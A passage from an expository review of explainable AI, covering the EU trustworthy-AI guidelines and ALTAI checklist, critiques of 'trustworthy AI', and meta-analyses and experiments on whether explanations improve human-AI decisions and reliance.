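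- **Privacy and data governance.** Developers should protect personal data, check its quality and control who has access to it.
- **Transparency.** People should be able to find out about the data, the system and the business model behind it. They should also know when they are dealing with AI.
- **Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness.** Developers should avoid unfair bias, make systems accessible to people with disabilities, and involve those whom the system affects.
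- **Societal and environmental well-being.** AI should benefit everyone, including future generations, and developers should consider its effects on society and the environment.
- **Accountability.** Somebody should be responsible for the system and its results. Auditors should be able to examine it, and people it harms should have a way to get redress.

Explanations are thus only part of one of the seven requirements. A lender could explain every decision perfectly and still fail on privacy, accuracy or discrimination. The requirements can also conflict. For example, a hospital may need to record patients' ethnicity to check its sepsis alert for bias, although keeping less personal data would be better for privacy. The group asked organisations to document such trade-offs and justify their choices.

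### What transparency requires

The group divided transparency into traceability, explainability and communication.

Traceability means documenting the data, how people gathered and labelled it, the algorithms and the resulting decisions. If the sepsis alert misses a patient, an investigator should be able to find out which version of the model was running, what input it received and which records it was trained on. None of this requires understanding the model's internal calculation. The investigator might find in the log that a blood test result arrived two hours late, which would place the fault in the hospital's data system.

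Explainability covers human decisions as well as the model. On the technical side, people should be able to understand and trace the system's decisions. When a system significantly affects people's lives, they should be able to demand a timely explanation of how it reaches decisions, suited to what they know. The group also wanted organisations to explain why they use the system, what design choices they made and how much its output influences the final decision. For example, a rejected applicant may care a great deal whether a loan officer ever overrules the model, which a feature attribution chart would not show.

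Communication means telling people that they are dealing with an AI system, what it can and cannot do, and how accurate it is. For the sepsis alert, this could be a note that half of the alerts on surgical wards are false. A doctor might find that note more useful than an explanation of each alert.

The expert group accepted that a black box's outputs cannot always be explained. When they can't, organisations may have to take other measures, such as making the system traceable and auditable and being frank about its capabilities, and the system as a whole must still respect fundamental rights. How much explanation is needed depends on the context and on how bad a mistake would be. The group contrasted shopping recommendations, where errors raise little ethical concern, with decisions about releasing an offender on parole.

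This position is sensible if the black box is needed. London would probably accept it, since traceability and audits help establish whether a system works. But it could also excuse a lender from explaining its decisions because it chose a black box, even if a short points table would predict default just as well. The group assumed that developers may have to trade accuracy for explainability, which Rudin disputes for tabular data.

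The assessment list at the end of the 2019 guidelines included a question about whether developers had tried to use the simplest and most interpretable model possible. A lender with a black box would at least have to consider such a model, though nothing obliged it to publish the result of the comparison.

### A checklist for developers

That list was a trial version. More than 350 organisations and individuals helped test it, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self-assessment* (2020). The expert group published the final list, known as ALTAI, on 17 July 2020. The group says on the website of the online version, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, that it responded to the feedback by shortening the list, removing overlaps and separating legal obligations from recommendations.

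*From P4 medicine to P5 medicine* counts 63 numbered questions in ALTAI, many with further questions attached, grouped under the seven requirements. Under human agency, an organisation considers whether users might rely on the system too much and whether the organisation has procedures to prevent this. Under fairness, it says whether it consulted the affected communities about the right definition of fairness. Other questions cover whether the system could make workers lose skills and whether independent third parties can audit it.

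Only two questions deal directly with explainability. One is "Did you explain the decision(s) of the AI system to the users?" The other is whether the organisation continuously surveys users to check that they understand the decisions. The question about the simplest possible model is no longer included.

A developer could answer yes to both questions while showing doctors a chart that misdescribes the model. The surveys would not detect this, because people can feel they understand an unfaithful explanation. An organisation that took the questions seriously would have to add its own checks, such as testing whether an explanation changes when the model does.

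When the organisation has finished, the online tool charts the organisation's own assessment of how well the system meets each requirement and gives recommendations. The instructions, *How to complete ALTAI*, state that the results are only meant to help identify areas for improvement, and that the expert group does not guarantee that an assessed system meets the requirements.

Experience with the list has been mixed. *ALTAI Tool for Assessing AI-Based Technologies* reports that partners in the SHAPES project's pilot studies found the tool reliable and easy to use. It also describes another study, in which researchers were unsure whether the list's definitions covered their work. In *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, Borg and Bronson (2021) applied ALTAI to a driver-assistance system under development and found most of it applicable. They thought they could disregard some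 of the questions on human agency and transparency, and that a parts supplier could not by itself answer the larger questions about society and the environment. They asked for versions adapted to particular industries and stages of development.

Scoring an AI system against requirements for trustworthiness may not show what needs fixing. For *Augmented intelligence with voice assistance and automated machine learning in Industry 5.0*, a team of business and technical staff used a scoring tool to assess a factory system that people could talk to. The system scored lower on human oversight and societal well-being than on the other requirements, but the tool gave no recommendations for either, so it didn't help the team find out what was behind the lower scores.

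*A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024) records the main complaint about ALTAI, which is that it sets no criterion for passing and leaves businesses to assess themselves. The defence is that the group designed it to make organisations think, and that a single pass mark would make little sense for both a film recommender and a sepsis alert. This is fair, but it means that patients and customers learn very little from hearing that an organisation has completed ALTAI.

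Outsiders would learn more from evidence they can inspect than from a "yes" on a private form, which they have to take on faith. *Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care* lists evidence a hospital could show for each requirement. For oversight, this includes a way for doctors to overrule the system, a display of its uncertainty, and rules for what happens when its confidence is low. For transparency, it includes logs that trace data and model versions, an explanation for each case, and a document for users describing the system's limits.

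### Is "trustworthy AI" the right goal?

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, one of the sharpest critics of the guidelines, was a member of the expert group that wrote them. On the day they appeared, he published *Ethics washing made in Europe* (2019) in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*. He called trustworthy AI a marketing story invented by industry, and complained that only four of the group's 52 members were ethicists and that far too many represented companies.

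Metzinger's main evidence was what happened to the "red lines", a list he had worked on with another member of things Europe should never do with AI. The list included lethal autonomous weapons, scoring of citizens by the state, and in principle the use of AI that people can no longer understand or control. Other members objected to the phrase "non-negotiable", and the final text discusses "critical concerns" instead of setting prohibitions. Even so, Metzinger thought the result was the best document of its kind in the world.

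The draft gives this criticism some support. It says that trustworthy AI "will generate user trust and facilitate broader uptake of AI", and repeatedly connects ethics with Europe's competitiveness. The draft thus partly treats trust as something to produce, and the placebic explanations show that trust can sometimes be produced without giving users any real information.

Smuha gives a different account of the group's aims, saying that it added requirements and questions to its principles so that endorsing the guidelines would not become an "empty PR-exercise". Public comments on the most disputed topics contradicted each other, as the members did. Some readers found the draft too negative about AI, and others found it too optimistic. The guidelines were voluntary, so firm prohibitions would have had no legal force. Metzinger was right that the group weakened the text, but lawmakers still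 went further than the guidelines when they banned some forms of social scoring in the EU's AI Act of 2024.

A more basic objection is that nobody can trust a machine at all. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) argues that trusting people involves more than predicting what they will do. It also means expecting them to act from goodwill, or holding them responsible for doing what they ought to. A car whose brakes fail has not betrayed its driver in the way a friend who breaks a promise has. Since AI has neither feelings nor responsibility, Ryan concludes that people can only rely on it, and that calling it trustworthy draws attention away from the people who should answer for it.

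This dispute is partly about what the word "trust" means. Lee and See's definition requires only that an agent will help someone reach their goals, which a machine can do. Ryan would call this reliance. But a doctor who trusts an alert is in a different state of mind from a nurse who must follow it against their own judgement, and researchers need a word for that difference.

The worry about responsibility is more important, and it depends on what is supposed to be trustworthy. Smuha says the three components (lawful, ethical and robust) apply to the actors and processes involved in AI systems, including the companies that build them and the organisations that use them. According to *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026), the guidelines assume that the systems themselves can be objects of trust. The guidelines' wording supports both readings, because they call the systems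 trustworthy but set requirements that only people can meet, such as offering redress to someone a system has harmed. Ryan's point is best taken as advice to name a responsible person or company whenever someone describes a system as trustworthy.

In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024) criticise how the idea of trustworthy AI was written into law. The Act's preamble refers to the 2019 guidelines, but the Act itself regulates systems according to their risks. Laux and colleagues argue that it therefore treats "trustworthy" as if it meant "of acceptable risk". They reviewed research on trust in public institutions and AI and found this far too simple. Whether citizens trust a government's use of AI depends on much besides the level of risk, so the law may fail to create the trust it promises. People might also trust systems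 that don't deserve it, or distrust ones that do.

An AI system's overall risk can be acceptable without the system being trustworthy for everyone it affects. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients with sepsis, 100 of whom also have kidney disease. Its sepsis alert misses 10 of the kidney patients and 10 of the other 900. The hospital might reasonably accept the overall miss rate of 2%, but the rate for kidney patients is 10%, which gives them good reason not to trust the alert.

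One defence of the Act is that a regulator can test and limit risks but cannot order citizens to trust something. A limit on risk can also apply to each group of patients separately, which would deal with the problem in the kidney example. Laux and colleagues' criticism is therefore stronger against the claim that the law will make people trust AI than against basing regulation on risk. A system that meets the Act's requirements has fulfilled one contract, in Jacovi and colleagues' sense, but a hospital or patient may need it to fulfil others.

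## Do explanations improve decisions on average?

Researchers have run enough experiments on explanations to combine the results and estimate an average effect, but the average is easy to misread because "improve" can mean several things. A user may decide better than they would without AI but worse than the AI would alone. They may also make fewer mistakes overall while accepting more bad advice.

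### One hundred decisions

Suppose a loan officer and an AI model each judge whether 100 applicants will repay. The numbers here are invented:

| Who is right | Cases |
|---|---|
| Both | 58 |
| Only the AI | 22 |
| Only the officer | 12 |
| Neither | 8 |

Working alone, the officer gets 58 + 12 = 70 cases right and the AI gets 58 + 22 = 80. Suppose the officer sees the AI's answer before making a final decision and changes nothing when the two agree, so only the 34 disagreements can affect the result. An officer who always knew whether they or the AI was right would get 92 cases right. This officer adopts the AI's answer in 18 of the 22 cases where only the AI is right and keeps their own in 3 of the 12 where only they are right, so they get 58 + 18 + 3 = 79 cases right.

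Augmentation means that a person with AI does better than the person alone, as the officer does here (79 cases right against 70). Synergy means that the person with AI does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. The officer doesn't achieve synergy, because the AI alone would have got 80 cases right.

The lender then adds an explanation to each prediction. When the officer and the AI disagree, the officer now adopts 21 of the AI's 22 right answers and 11 of its 12 wrong ones, so the score rises to 80. A researcher who measured only accuracy would report a small benefit. But the officer now rejects only one of the AI's 20 wrong answers, down from three, and has become slightly worse at telling good advice from bad. When the two disagreed, the officer's adoption rate rose from 82% to 95% for the AI's right answers and from 75% to 92% for its wrong ones.

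The lender might even lose money. The officer gets three cases right that were wrong before, but gets two wrong that were right before. If those two are large loans that default, they could cost the lender more than it gains from the other three.

If an explanation instead helped the officer spot errors, so that they still adopted the AI's answer in 18 of the 22 cases but kept their own in 7 of the 12, the score would be 83, which is synergy. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) point out that people complement an AI system only if they follow it when it is right and override it when it is wrong, and that explanations have rarely brought the expected benefit.

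### Measuring both kinds of mistake

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two ratios that keep these effects apart:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switches to the AI's answer, out of all those where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the person keeps their own answer, out of all those where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong.

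The loan officer starts with a relative AI reliance of 18/22 = 0.82 and a relative self-reliance of 3/12 = 0.25. The explanation changes these to 0.95 and 0.08. Someone who always copied the AI would score 1 and 0, and someone who always ignored it would score 0 and 1, so each ratio means little without the other.

To calculate the ratios, researchers must ask people for an answer both before and after showing them the advice. Otherwise, they can't tell whether a person who agrees with the AI followed it or reached the same answer independently. Many professionals see the advice before they have formed a view, so this procedure may not match how they work. The ratios also leave out the 66 cases in which the officer and the AI agree at first. If an explanation looked so odd that the officer reversed a mistake they shared with the AI, the ratios would not count that correction.

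Schemmer and colleagues measured these ratios in 199 people judging whether hotel reviews were fake. Highlighting the words that influenced the AI raised relative AI reliance from 30% to 39%, while relative self-reliance hardly changed (72% and 69%). This result is better than the loan officer's because people accepted more good advice without clearly accepting more bad advice.

Other experiments have found a trade-off. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led to higher relative AI reliance than explanations based only on features, but lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, but there was no evidence that people had become better at telling right advice from wrong. Raees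 and Papangelis describe relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance together as one of three main ways to assess appropriate reliance, and say researchers have done little to check how valid any of the three is across different fields.

Most experiments report accuracy and not these ratios, so the studies that combine many experiments have to use accuracy or similar measures of performance.

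### Putting experiments on one scale

A gain of five percentage points might be large in one task and trivial in another. To compare experiments, researchers divide the difference between two groups' average scores by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary:

effect size = (average with explanation − average without) / standard deviation.

If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, an effect size of 0.5 is a gain of 5 points. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The analyses below use Hedges' g, a version that corrects for the tendency of small experiments to give values that are too large.

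A meta-analysis averages the effect sizes from many experiments, giving more weight to the more precise ones. The result usually comes with a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of average effects that fit the data.

The results of the experiments in a meta-analysis would vary somewhat by chance even if the true effect were the same in all of them. Variation beyond this is called heterogeneity, and it suggests that the effect depends on the task, the people or the system. Researchers often report it as I², the percentage of the variation in results that is not due to chance.

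### What explanations add to a prediction

Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) made the first estimate of explanations' average effect on decisions in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*. They found 393 articles, but only nine had suitable experiments and reported enough detail. Haag did another meta-analysis in 2026, with 27 articles. Both analyses cover tasks in which people choose between set answers, and measure how often they choose correctly.

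| Comparison | Schemmer and colleagues (2022) | Haag (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations against no AI | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) |
| AI with explanations against AI without them | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |

The top row shows that people do considerably better with explained advice than with no advice, but that difference includes the effect of the predictions. The bottom row isolates the effect of the explanations, which is tiny. If the standard deviation were 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.09 would mean about one more correct decision in every 110.

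The newer analysis mainly made the estimate more precise. In 2022 the data were compatible with a modest benefit, no effect or slight harm. Haag's comparison of AI with and without explanations included 7,706 participants, and its interval contains only small benefits.

Even this small benefit may be overstated. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, which depends partly on whether researchers assigned people to groups at random and whether they dropped participants afterwards. The average effect was 0.28 in the four studies with a high risk of bias, 0.11 in those that raised some concerns, and 0.05 in those with a low risk. The interval for the low-risk studies runs from −0.04 to 0.14, so they are compatible with no benefit. Leaving out only the four high-risk studies reduces the overall estimate to 0.07, with an interval that just includes zero.

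Haag's ratings were also fairly lenient. A study could count as low risk without a published analysis plan, because researchers in many of these fields rarely publish one. Such a plan makes it harder to run several analyses and report only the most favourable.

### Does the type of explanation matter?

Haag found no reliable difference between the three common types of explanation. Compared with AI predictions alone, the average effect was 0.11 for feature attributions (interval 0.02 to 0.19), 0.07 for similar past cases (−0.14 to 0.27) and −0.02 for counterfactuals (−0.26 to 0.21). Only the result for feature attributions was statistically significant, but the other two intervals contain its whole interval. The data are therefore too imprecise to rank the three types or to show that they are equally good.

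Haag suggests that an explanation's effect depends on how well it suits the task. A counterfactual might help someone explore how a model behaves, but slow down someone who has to sort cases quickly. If so, averaging the effect of each type of explanation over many tasks would hide differences that a designer needs to know about. The idea is plausible, but the meta-analysis can't confirm it because it did not measure how well each explanation suited its task.

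### What the average can hide

An average near zero could mean that explanations almost never matter, or that they help in some experiments and do harm in others. In 2022, Schemmer and colleagues calculated a prediction interval, which estimates where the true effect would fall in a new setting. It ran from −0.59 to 0.74, so an organisation adding explanations to its system could have expected anything from a moderate loss to a moderate gain.

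Haag's larger set of experiments is more consistent than this suggests. When Haag removed five unusual results out of 68, I² fell from 50% to 15%, and the average effect barely changed, from 0.09 to 0.10. Explanations therefore seem to have made little difference to accuracy in most of these experiments, while a few settings produced unusually large effects in one direction or the other.

People may use advice differently even when their accuracy barely changes. In the loan example, the explanation raised the officer's score by one point, but the officer caught fewer of the AI's errors. A meta-analysis of accuracy would show only the one-point gain, and it would count every mistake as equally bad.

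Haag's analysis also leaves out some of the benefits that people expect from explanations. Haag excluded experiments that showed explanations only after a task to help people with the next one, so the analysis doesn't test whether people learn from explanations. It doesn't cover how long decisions took or whether users could justify them. In some experiments, the group without explanations still saw how confident the AI was, which may have helped them and made the explanations look less useful.

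Most of the explanations were post hoc, so the result is a reason not to expect much from a feature attribution chart attached to a black box. It provides little evidence about Rudin's proposal to replace the black box with a model people can read. Testing that proposal would require giving one group the points table and another a black box of similar accuracy.

Haag excluded 82 otherwise relevant articles because they lacked a suitable comparison group, such as people who saw the AI's predictions without explanations.

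### The case of saliency maps

Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 studies of one kind of explanation, saliency maps. Of these, 47 compared people who saw the maps with people who did not. Performance improved in at least one respect in 55% of the 47, got worse in 30% and stayed the same in 70%. The figures add up to more than 100% because one study can report several results.

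These percentages do not show that saliency maps help more often than not. A study that found a benefit in one condition and harm in five others would count once as a benefit and once as a harm, and the percentages do not show how large any effect was. Müller warns against reading much into them and instead looks at the tasks participants had to do.

In some studies, people had to work out what the AI was doing, for instance by predicting its answer or checking whether it relied on something irrelevant. Saliency maps were most consistently useful for detecting this kind of bias.

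In other studies, people classified the images themselves, which is closer to decision support. The maps rarely helped in these studies, whether people were sorting everyday objects or telling similar birds apart. Two studies found benefits with simple images, but they compared the maps with random guessing or random image segments, which are easy to beat.

When people were studying the AI, the maps helped mostly when the AI was wrong, but when people were classifying images, the maps helped only when the AI was right. The second result counts against the claim that explanations help users catch errors, because people making decisions need the most help when the advice is wrong. One reason may be that a map can look almost the same for a right and a wrong prediction.

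Learning was an exception. People who were taught to tell similar categories apart using saliency maps classified images more accurately in a later test. This was tested in only a couple of studies, but it suggests that explanations may be more useful in training than when shown with each decision.

The evidence is uneven. Müller deliberately included studies of any quality, and only about half of them reported a statistical analysis of people's performance. At least 62% used laypeople, so the results may not apply to specialists reading images from their own field.

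### When people and AI do better together

Besides asking whether an explanation adds anything to a prediction, an organisation may want to know whether it should combine a person with an AI system at all. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment reported how well people performed alone, the AI alone and the two together.

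On average, people with AI did better than people alone, with an effect size of 0.64. But they did worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, with an effect size of −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07). So the experiments found augmentation but not synergy, as in the example of the loan officer who scored 79.

The figure for augmentation may be too high. In an earlier version of the analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that researchers were more likely to publish experiments in which AI helped people, but they found no such signs for synergy.

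Almost none of the variation in synergy between results was due to chance (I² = 98%). Much of it depended on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, the human-AI combination outperformed both (effect size 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (−0.54).

In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people working with an AI did worse than the AI alone at spotting fake hotel reviews, but better than either people or the AI alone at identifying birds. The AI was right 73% of the time in both tasks. People spotting fake reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI's advice.

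Another, simpler reason is that a person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems studied. The loan officer, who scores 70 alone, has to get at least 11 more cases right with the AI's advice to beat the AI's 80. If the officer scored 80 alone and the AI scored 70, one more correct case would be enough for synergy. AI systems have improved greatly since 2023 and now outperform people at more tasks, so synergy in those tasks is probably harder to achieve.

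The type of task mattered too. When people chose between set options, the person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.27). When people created something, such as text or an image, the pair did better on average (0.19), although only 34 effect sizes came from such tasks and the confidence interval included zero. Vaccaro and colleagues think this is because a person can supply the idea and leave the routine parts to the AI. In most decision tasks, the person and the AI each do the whole task, and any differences between their answers then have to be resolved.

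Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference to synergy or augmentation, and neither did showing how confident the AI was. They suggest that researchers should pay less attention to these features and more to how people and AI divide the work. Their evidence on explanations is less direct than Haag's, because it comes partly from comparing different experiments, which also differ in tasks, participants and AI systems. But both analyses found that explanations had little effect on average.

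An organisation may have good reason to keep a person involved in its decisions even when there is no synergy. The law may require a person to decide, or a person may prevent a few rare but disastrous errors that hardly affect average accuracy. Augmentation is then the more relevant measure, because the organisation has already decided to keep a person involved and needs to know how to help that person decide well.

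### Do people need feedback to use explanations?

The experiments may have given explanations an unfair test. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) examined what chances people had to learn during the studies in the 74 articles behind Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis. In a typical study, people had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on the right answer after each case. Only 10 of the 74 articles included conditions with such feedback.

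Explanations could help users much more if they learn whether the AI's predictions were right. Suppose the lender's AI tends to be wrong when its attribution chart gives most of the weight to a short credit history. An officer who learns the outcome of each case might notice this after a few dozen applicants and start to distrust such predictions. Without the outcomes, the officer can't tell which charts accompany mistakes.

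The reanalysis fits this idea. The effect size for synergy was 0.30 when people had both explanations and feedback, and −0.31 when they had explanations but no feedback. Feedback made no clear difference in conditions without explanations.

These numbers compare the person and the AI working together with the better of the two alone. They do not measure what the explanations added, so −0.31 does not mean that explanations made decisions worse. The positive result is also uncertain, because it rests on only 24 effect sizes and its interval (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero. The negative result rests on 148 effect sizes, and its interval (−0.48 to −0.11) excludes zero.

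A bigger problem is that none of the 74 articles varied feedback experimentally. Researchers who gave people feedback may also have chosen tasks that were easier to learn, or tasks at which people were already better than the AI. Berger and colleagues tried to account for this by adding each characteristic recorded by Vaccaro and colleagues to their analysis, and the direction of the results stayed the same. That makes the finding more credible, but unrecorded differences between the studies could still explain it. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that assign feedback at random.

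Hullman and colleagues argue that some experiments give people too little information to succeed. If even a perfectly rational person could not tell from the screen when the AI was likely to be wrong, the experiment can't show that people are bad at using advice. This is a fair criticism of conclusions about human ability, but a weaker defence of the explanations, since real users may have no more information than the participants did.

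Feedback at work is often slow or incomplete. A lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. The lender could have new staff practise on old loans with known outcomes, showing them the AI's prediction and explanation before revealing whether the borrower repaid. But these records include only applicants the lender accepted, so staff would get little practice at recognising good applicants the AI wrongly rejects.

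## When do explanations help, and when do they mislead?

The average effect of explanations on accuracy is close to zero, but an average cannot show why an explanation helps in one task and fails in another. Laboratory experiments are better suited to finding out why, because researchers can control when the AI is wrong and change only one part of what people see. Most of these experiments test online workers on unfamiliar tasks, so the results may not apply to professionals.

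### More agreement, right or wrong

If an AI is much more accurate than the people it advises, anything that makes them agree with it more often will raise their accuracy, even if they learn nothing about when it is wrong. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) avoided this problem by using questions that people and the AI answered about equally well. Online workers, about 100 in each group, decided whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. The AI was correct on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Participants learned the right answer after each question.

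Some participants saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation was usually highlighted words that LIME had identified as influential, and for logic questions it was a short argument written by a person.

People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone on all three tasks, but adding explanations did not help significantly more than showing just the AI's answer and confidence. On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlighted words as an explanation.

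On beer reviews and logic questions, these totals were similar because explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. For example, a review might praise a beer's colour and smell but end by calling it undrinkable. If the AI labels the review positive and highlights the praise, a hurried reader may accept the label without reading to the end.

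Bansal and colleagues tried to prevent this by also highlighting words that supported the opposite answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their accuracy did not rise significantly. One difficulty is that an unsure AI can still be right most of the time. The AI correctly classified 18 of the 25 beer reviews on which it was least confident, so people who rejected all 25 answers would have been wrong more often than right.

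### Being able to read the model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 online workers that bear on Rudin's proposal to replace black boxes with readable models.

Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments using a model that multiplied each feature by a fixed weight and added up the results. Some could see the weights, while others saw only the prediction. The model used either two features or eight, but the two versions gave the same predictions for nearly every apartment. For each apartment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate.

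People who could see the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. But on ten ordinary apartments, they followed it no more closely than other people followed the eight-feature black box, although everyone would have been more accurate on average if they had copied the model.

The last apartment was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who could not, even though the $350,000 weight was on their screens. The researchers found the same result when they repeated the experiment with 750 new people and prices a tenth as high.

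Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that people overlooked the unusual number of bathrooms because the weights gave them too much to read. Two results support this. People who saw all eight weights were the worst at guessing the model's predictions and made the least accurate estimates for ordinary apartments. When the researchers added a note that an apartment was unusual, people who saw the weights corrected the model about as much as those who did not.

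These experiments suggest that being able to read a model doesn't ensure that users will notice its errors. They are weaker evidence against reading models before release. The doctors who caught the asthma rule were examining the model rather than deciding about a patient, and they knew enough medicine to see that the rule was dangerous.

### Confidence without accuracy

Short explanations can also fail to help. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020) asked 300 online workers to judge either whether a person had a high income or whether a criminal defendant would reoffend within two years. For each task, 50 people had no AI, 50 saw an AI's prediction, and 50 saw both the prediction and a rule naming a few features that determined the prediction regardless of the others.

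On the income task, the AI was correct about 84% of the time and its predictions made people more accurate, but the rules added no significant gain. On the reoffending task, the AI was correct about 69% of the time and people working alone were correct 64% of the time, and neither predictions nor rules helped significantly. People followed correct predictions more often than wrong ones, but the rules did not significantly improve this. Only 14 of the 200 people with AI were more accurate than the predictions they saw, and 10 of them had seen no rules.

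Groups of 50 are too small to rule out a modest benefit from explanations. Participants learned the right answer after each of their 50 cases, as in Bansal and colleagues' experiments. Berger and colleagues' reanalysis suggested that such feedback might make explanations useful, but it was not enough in these two studies.

Researchers can separate the effect of an AI's prediction from the effect of its explanation by revealing them one at a time. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 people solved puzzles by working out the missing panel of a visual pattern. They answered first without help, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing either a written explanation from a language model or a map of the parts of the image that had most influenced the AI.

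| | Correct answers | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the AI's answer | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After seeing its answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After seeing the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer increased people's accuracy but not their confidence, while the explanation increased only their confidence. This mismatch between confidence and accuracy is a problem for a user who has to decide when to ask a colleague for a second opinion.

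The staged design may understate how much explanations help, since people who have just decided whether to follow the AI may be reluctant to change their minds again. A second experiment by Cohen and colleagues avoids this problem, because each of its 100 participants answered only once, with one kind of support or none. People without AI solved 25% of the puzzles, and the groups with AI solved between 54% and 61%. Those who saw explanations did not differ significantly from those who saw only the AI's answer, but with 20 people in each group, the experiment could have detected only a large difference.

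Explanations may also change what people believe about the task. In *Expl(AI)ned*, Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) had laypeople play an investment game and property professionals estimate the asking prices of German apartments. Participants worked alone, with AI predictions, or with both predictions and explanations. According to an earlier version of the paper, people who saw how the AI weighed each piece of information changed how they weighed it themselves. Their beliefs about which information mattered changed unevenly, which the researchers interpret as confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence that fits existing beliefs.

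A loan officer who already distrusts applicants with short credit histories might treat a feature attribution chart as proof that they are right, while ignoring a part that contradicts another of their beliefs. If several officers use the same system, they may all adopt the same mistaken view from it, so asking a colleague would be less likely to expose the error.

### When checking is cheaper than solving

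Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that overreliance is often a reasonable choice rather than a sign of laziness or gullibility. People weigh the effort of checking the AI's answer against what they would gain by checking, and in most earlier experiments the explanation saved them little effort. For example, reading an AI's argument about a passage can take as much work as reading the passage itself.

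An invented example shows how this works. Someone earns 100 cents for finding the right exit from a maze, and the AI is right 80% of the time. The person can accept the AI's answer, which earns 80 cents on average with no effort. They can solve the maze alone, which earns 100 cents minus the effort of solving it. Or they can check the AI's explanation and solve the maze themselves only when the check reveals a mistake, which happens 20% of the time. If effort is also measured in cents, the three choices are worth:

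| Maze and explanation | Effort to solve | Effort to check | Accept | Solve | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy maze, path drawn on it | 5 | 3 | 80 | 95 | **96** |
| Hard maze, path drawn on it | 40 | 5 | 80 | 60 | **87** |
| Hard maze, path described in words | 40 | 30 | **80** | 60 | 62 |

In an easy maze, explaining the AI's answer makes almost no difference to overreliance, because people would solve the maze themselves without the explanation. In a hard maze, they would accept the AI's answer if it came without an explanation, but check it if the explanation showed them the path. If the explanation describes the path in words, following it takes too much effort, so they go back to accepting the answer.

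In general, checking is better than accepting when

effort to check < (1 − p) × (reward − effort to solve),

where p is the AI's accuracy. This has an awkward consequence. If the AI in the hard maze were right 99% of the time, checking would be worthwhile only if it cost less than 0.6 cents of effort. Users of a very accurate system therefore have little reason to check it, unless a mistake would be very costly.

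Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea on 731 online workers, who had to say which of four exits a maze led to. The AI was right 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the path it drew went through a wall. They measured overreliance as the share of the AI's wrong answers that people accepted.

In the first study, of 340 people, drawing the path reduced overreliance and made people more accurate in mazes of 50 by 50 squares, but did not measurably reduce overreliance in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25. The second study replaced the drawing with written directions such as "left, up, right", and overreliance was about as high as with no explanation. In a later study of 114 people, overreliance fell when the payment for a right answer rose from 1 cent to 50 cents.

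The researchers also tried making mistakes as obvious as possible by colouring the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the people who saw this accepted a wrong answer, but there were only 15 of them.

The experiments show that overreliance is not inevitable, and their results fit the cost-benefit account well. But explanations are rarely as easy to check as they were in the mazes, where every wrong answer came with a visible fault that people could recognise without special knowledge. A chart explaining a wrong loan prediction, for example, may look just like one explaining a right prediction.

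### Explanations that let people verify the answer

Fok and Weld (2023) generalized from this difference in *In Search of Verifiability*, arguing that explanations help people make decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. By "help" they mean achieving synergy.

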